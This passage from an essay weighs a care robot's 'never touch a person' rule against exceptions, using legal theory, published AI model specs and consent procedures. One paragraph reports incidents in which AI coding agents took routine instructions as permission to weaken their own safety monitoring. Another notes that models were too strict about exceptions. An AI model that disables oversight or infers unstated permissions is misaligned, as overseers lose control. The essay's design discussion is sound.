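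A flat ban would also weaken the company's reason to detect emergencies. If its robot may not help a choking person, the company might see no point in paying for a choking detector. The essay in *In Tribute* discusses people and firms that avoid information because it could be used against them, and how the law responds. It cites *The T.J. Hooper*, in which a court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because they had not fitted radios that could have warned them. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't escape blame just because its robot didn't detect the choking. Even a robot that may never touch people should detect choking and phone for help.

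### How often does the situation recur?

Lawyers have a related debate about when to decide what a law requires. "Do not drive above 60 miles per hour" is a rule, because the lawmaker settles its content before anyone drives. "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard, because a court settles much of its content afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for courts judging what they did.

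The comparison depends heavily on how often the same situation recurs. If writing a rule costs R more than writing a standard, and applying them costs r and s each time, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases n satisfies

n > R / (s − r)

Suppose the makers need 200 hours to draft, test and verify a clause, while an operator needs three minutes to judge a case. If the robot can apply the clause in almost no time, the clause saves as much time as it took to make after 4,000 cases. At the invented frequencies used earlier for 1,000 homes, a clause about brushing a hand while passing a cup would reach that point in about five weeks, one about stumbles in two years, and one about falling shelves in 8,000 years.

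The last figure shows what the comparison leaves out by including only working time. When a shelf is falling or someone stumbles, the robot has no time to ask an operator. Frequency is a better guide for contact that can wait, such as straightening a sleeping resident's blanket.

Kaplow also points out that a law's complexity is separate from when its content is settled, so a rule can have many exceptions and a standard can be a single vague sentence. "Never touch a person unless their airway is blocked" is therefore as much a rule as "never touch a person". Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires of them. The exception for a blocked airway keeps this advantage of settling the content early. "Never touch a person without good reason" would lose it, because nobody would know what it allowed until an investigator had ruled on an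 injury.

### What AI developers treat as firm

Companies that train general-purpose AI models have to make the same choice for a very wide range of situations. OpenAI publishes its answer in the Model Spec, its description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the version of 29 October 2026 is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same.

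The instructions differ in what can override them. Only OpenAI can issue root-level instructions, and only in the Spec. Users can override user-level principles by saying so explicitly. Guidelines are weaker, because context alone can override them.

In March 2026, OpenAI said it wanted a fairly small set of rules that neither users nor developers could override and a larger set of defaults, to give both groups as much freedom as safety allows. A user's request for help making a bomb does not override the rule against giving it, but a user's request to be made fun of normally overrides the default policy against abuse.

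The bomb rule satisfies all three premises. Few people who ask have a legitimate need, a model can't check what they say about themselves, and one wrongly granted request could kill many people. The person who asks to be mocked is the one who might be hurt, much like the resident who wants help getting out of the chair.

A root-level rule can still contain an exception. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". A model may therefore assume that nothing is at stake only if someone tells it so. The makers could copy this pattern, so that the robot could be given permission to touch but would never infer it.

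Which rules are firm can also change. In the same update, OpenAI moved a principle, that models should control and communicate side effects, from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment that it makes no practical difference.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes two broad approaches to guiding a model, one based on clear rules and decision procedures and the other on good values and judgement. Anthropic mostly prefers the second, which it compares to trusting experienced senior professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for things that its model Claude should never do, and explains its reasons for these too, because it wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree.

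Anthropic writes that bright lines make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. The company therefore reserves them for especially high-stakes behaviour.

The care robot's makers can borrow these reasons more safely than the rules. OpenAI's firm rules are mostly prohibitions, and a chatbot can usually obey a prohibition by declining to answer, which may annoy the user or force them to look elsewhere. A robot can obey any number of prohibitions by standing still, but standing still next to a choking person is dangerous. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) also note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing documents of this kind.

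### Permissions that nobody gave

Language models were usually too strict when researchers asked them to decide about exceptions, but an AI agent can also be too quick to infer permission. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

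A care robot could make the same kind of mistake with "get Mum ready for bed". The daughter who says this may want the robot to fetch a nightdress and turn down the covers. If the robot took it as permission to undress her mother, it would be reading an exception into an instruction that didn't mention touching. "Never" should be literal at least in the sense that an instruction about something else doesn't lift the ban.

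The makers can let the robot infer restrictions more freely than permissions, since a mistaken permission usually does more harm. The robot should treat a flinch from the resident as a reason to stop, even if nobody has said "stop". During a rescue, however, stopping can be fatal, so the makers should decide beforehand what the robot does if a choking person struggles.

### Asking first and reporting afterwards

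The makers can also choose a middle option between a flat ban and letting the robot apply exceptions by itself, which is to have it ask a human before each contact. Similarly, Mowshowitz reports that under OpenAI's new Spec, a model should check with a person it expects to regret a request on reflection. The model may raise things the person has overlooked, but it should not treat its own prediction "as a decision the user has already made". The robot would likewise still ask a resident who usually accepts an arm.

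If the robot asks a remote operator, the operator has to handle its false alarms. With the detector from the earlier example and 20 encounters a day in each home, 1,000 homes would send about 219 emergency alarms a day, about 19 of them real. An operator who rejects 200 alarms a day may start rejecting them by habit. The robot should therefore ask the person in front of it first and send the operator only the alarms that this doesn't resolve, with live video.

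The makers also have to decide what the robot should do if nobody replies. For most contact, it should treat silence as a no. For choking, it could call the operator, prepare to help, and go ahead if it has heard nothing after ten seconds. A blocked airway can cause brain damage within minutes, which leaves time for a ten-second wait, but a robot that waited indefinitely would in effect follow the flat ban whenever the connection failed.

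Alternatively, the robot can act at once and report every exception it uses. This avoids delaying a rescue but doesn't prevent a mistaken one. The main benefit is that the company can later spot problems from an unexpectedly high number of reports, since justified rescues are rare. If the company expects five a year in 1,000 homes, based on accident records, and the robots report 300, the detector is faulty, the clause is too broad or the robots are causing emergencies. A separate recorder that the robot can't edit should produce the reports, or the company will only learn about the contacts that the robot logged as exceptions.

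Asking the operator first is best when a delay does little harm and a mistake is hard to undo, as when lifting a patient, while reporting afterwards is best when a delay could kill. Neither is much use for restraint, because the operator can't easily tell over a video link who is really a nurse, and a report doesn't help a patient the robot has already held down.

### Telling a firm "never" from a loose one

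The makers can find out whether a particular resident means "never" literally by asking about the strongest case for an exception. The case should rule out any other rescue, because people like to assume that a neighbour will turn up in time. The makers could ask, "You are alone and choking. The robot is certain of it, and nobody else can reach you before you die. It can clear your airway, and the worst you'd have is a bruise. Should it touch you?"

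A resident who says yes didn't mean "never" literally, and the makers can go on to ask about less extreme cases. If the resident says no, weaker cases for rescue are probably not worth asking about. The answer doesn't settle whether the rule applies to help the resident requests, though, because someone who would refuse a rescue might still want an arm to lean on when they ask for one.

The makers should then ask for the reason, since different reasons call for different responses.

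| Reason for refusing | How firm it is | What the makers should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone would come" | Unclear, as the resident has changed the case | Describe the case again |
| "It would get it wrong" | Firm while the robot is unreliable | Show the error rates, and ask again if they improve |
| "It would break my ribs" | Firm about force | Ask about gentler help |
| "I'd rather die than have a machine handle me" | Firm | Accept the answer |

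A resident who can't give a reason for saying "never" may still mean it literally. Once the makers have presented the case clearly, they shouldn't keep arguing, because a tired resident might grant an exception just to end the conversation.

Finally, the makers should record the refusal as a decision. The record should include the case as they described it, the resident's answer and reasons, the date, and a note that they explained the resident could die. Without this record, anyone reading the flat ban later can't tell whether the resident rejected rescue or nobody asked. Someone independent, such as the resident's doctor, should also confirm that the resident understood the choice.

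The resident can refuse a rescue only for themselves. A visitor who chokes at the dinner table has made no such decision, so "never touch a person" has to become two rules:

□(touch(robot, resident) → withdrawn)
□(touch(robot, visitor) → request(visitor) ∨ emergency(visitor))

Here "withdrawn" means that the resident has taken back the refusal, and until then the first formula is a flat ban. The makers also need to agree with the resident on what counts as taking it back. A resident who can't breathe may reach for the robot in panic. Some people would want the robot to treat that as a change of mind, while others would want it to follow the decision they made when calm. The makers should ask about this in the same conversation and record the answer with the refusal.
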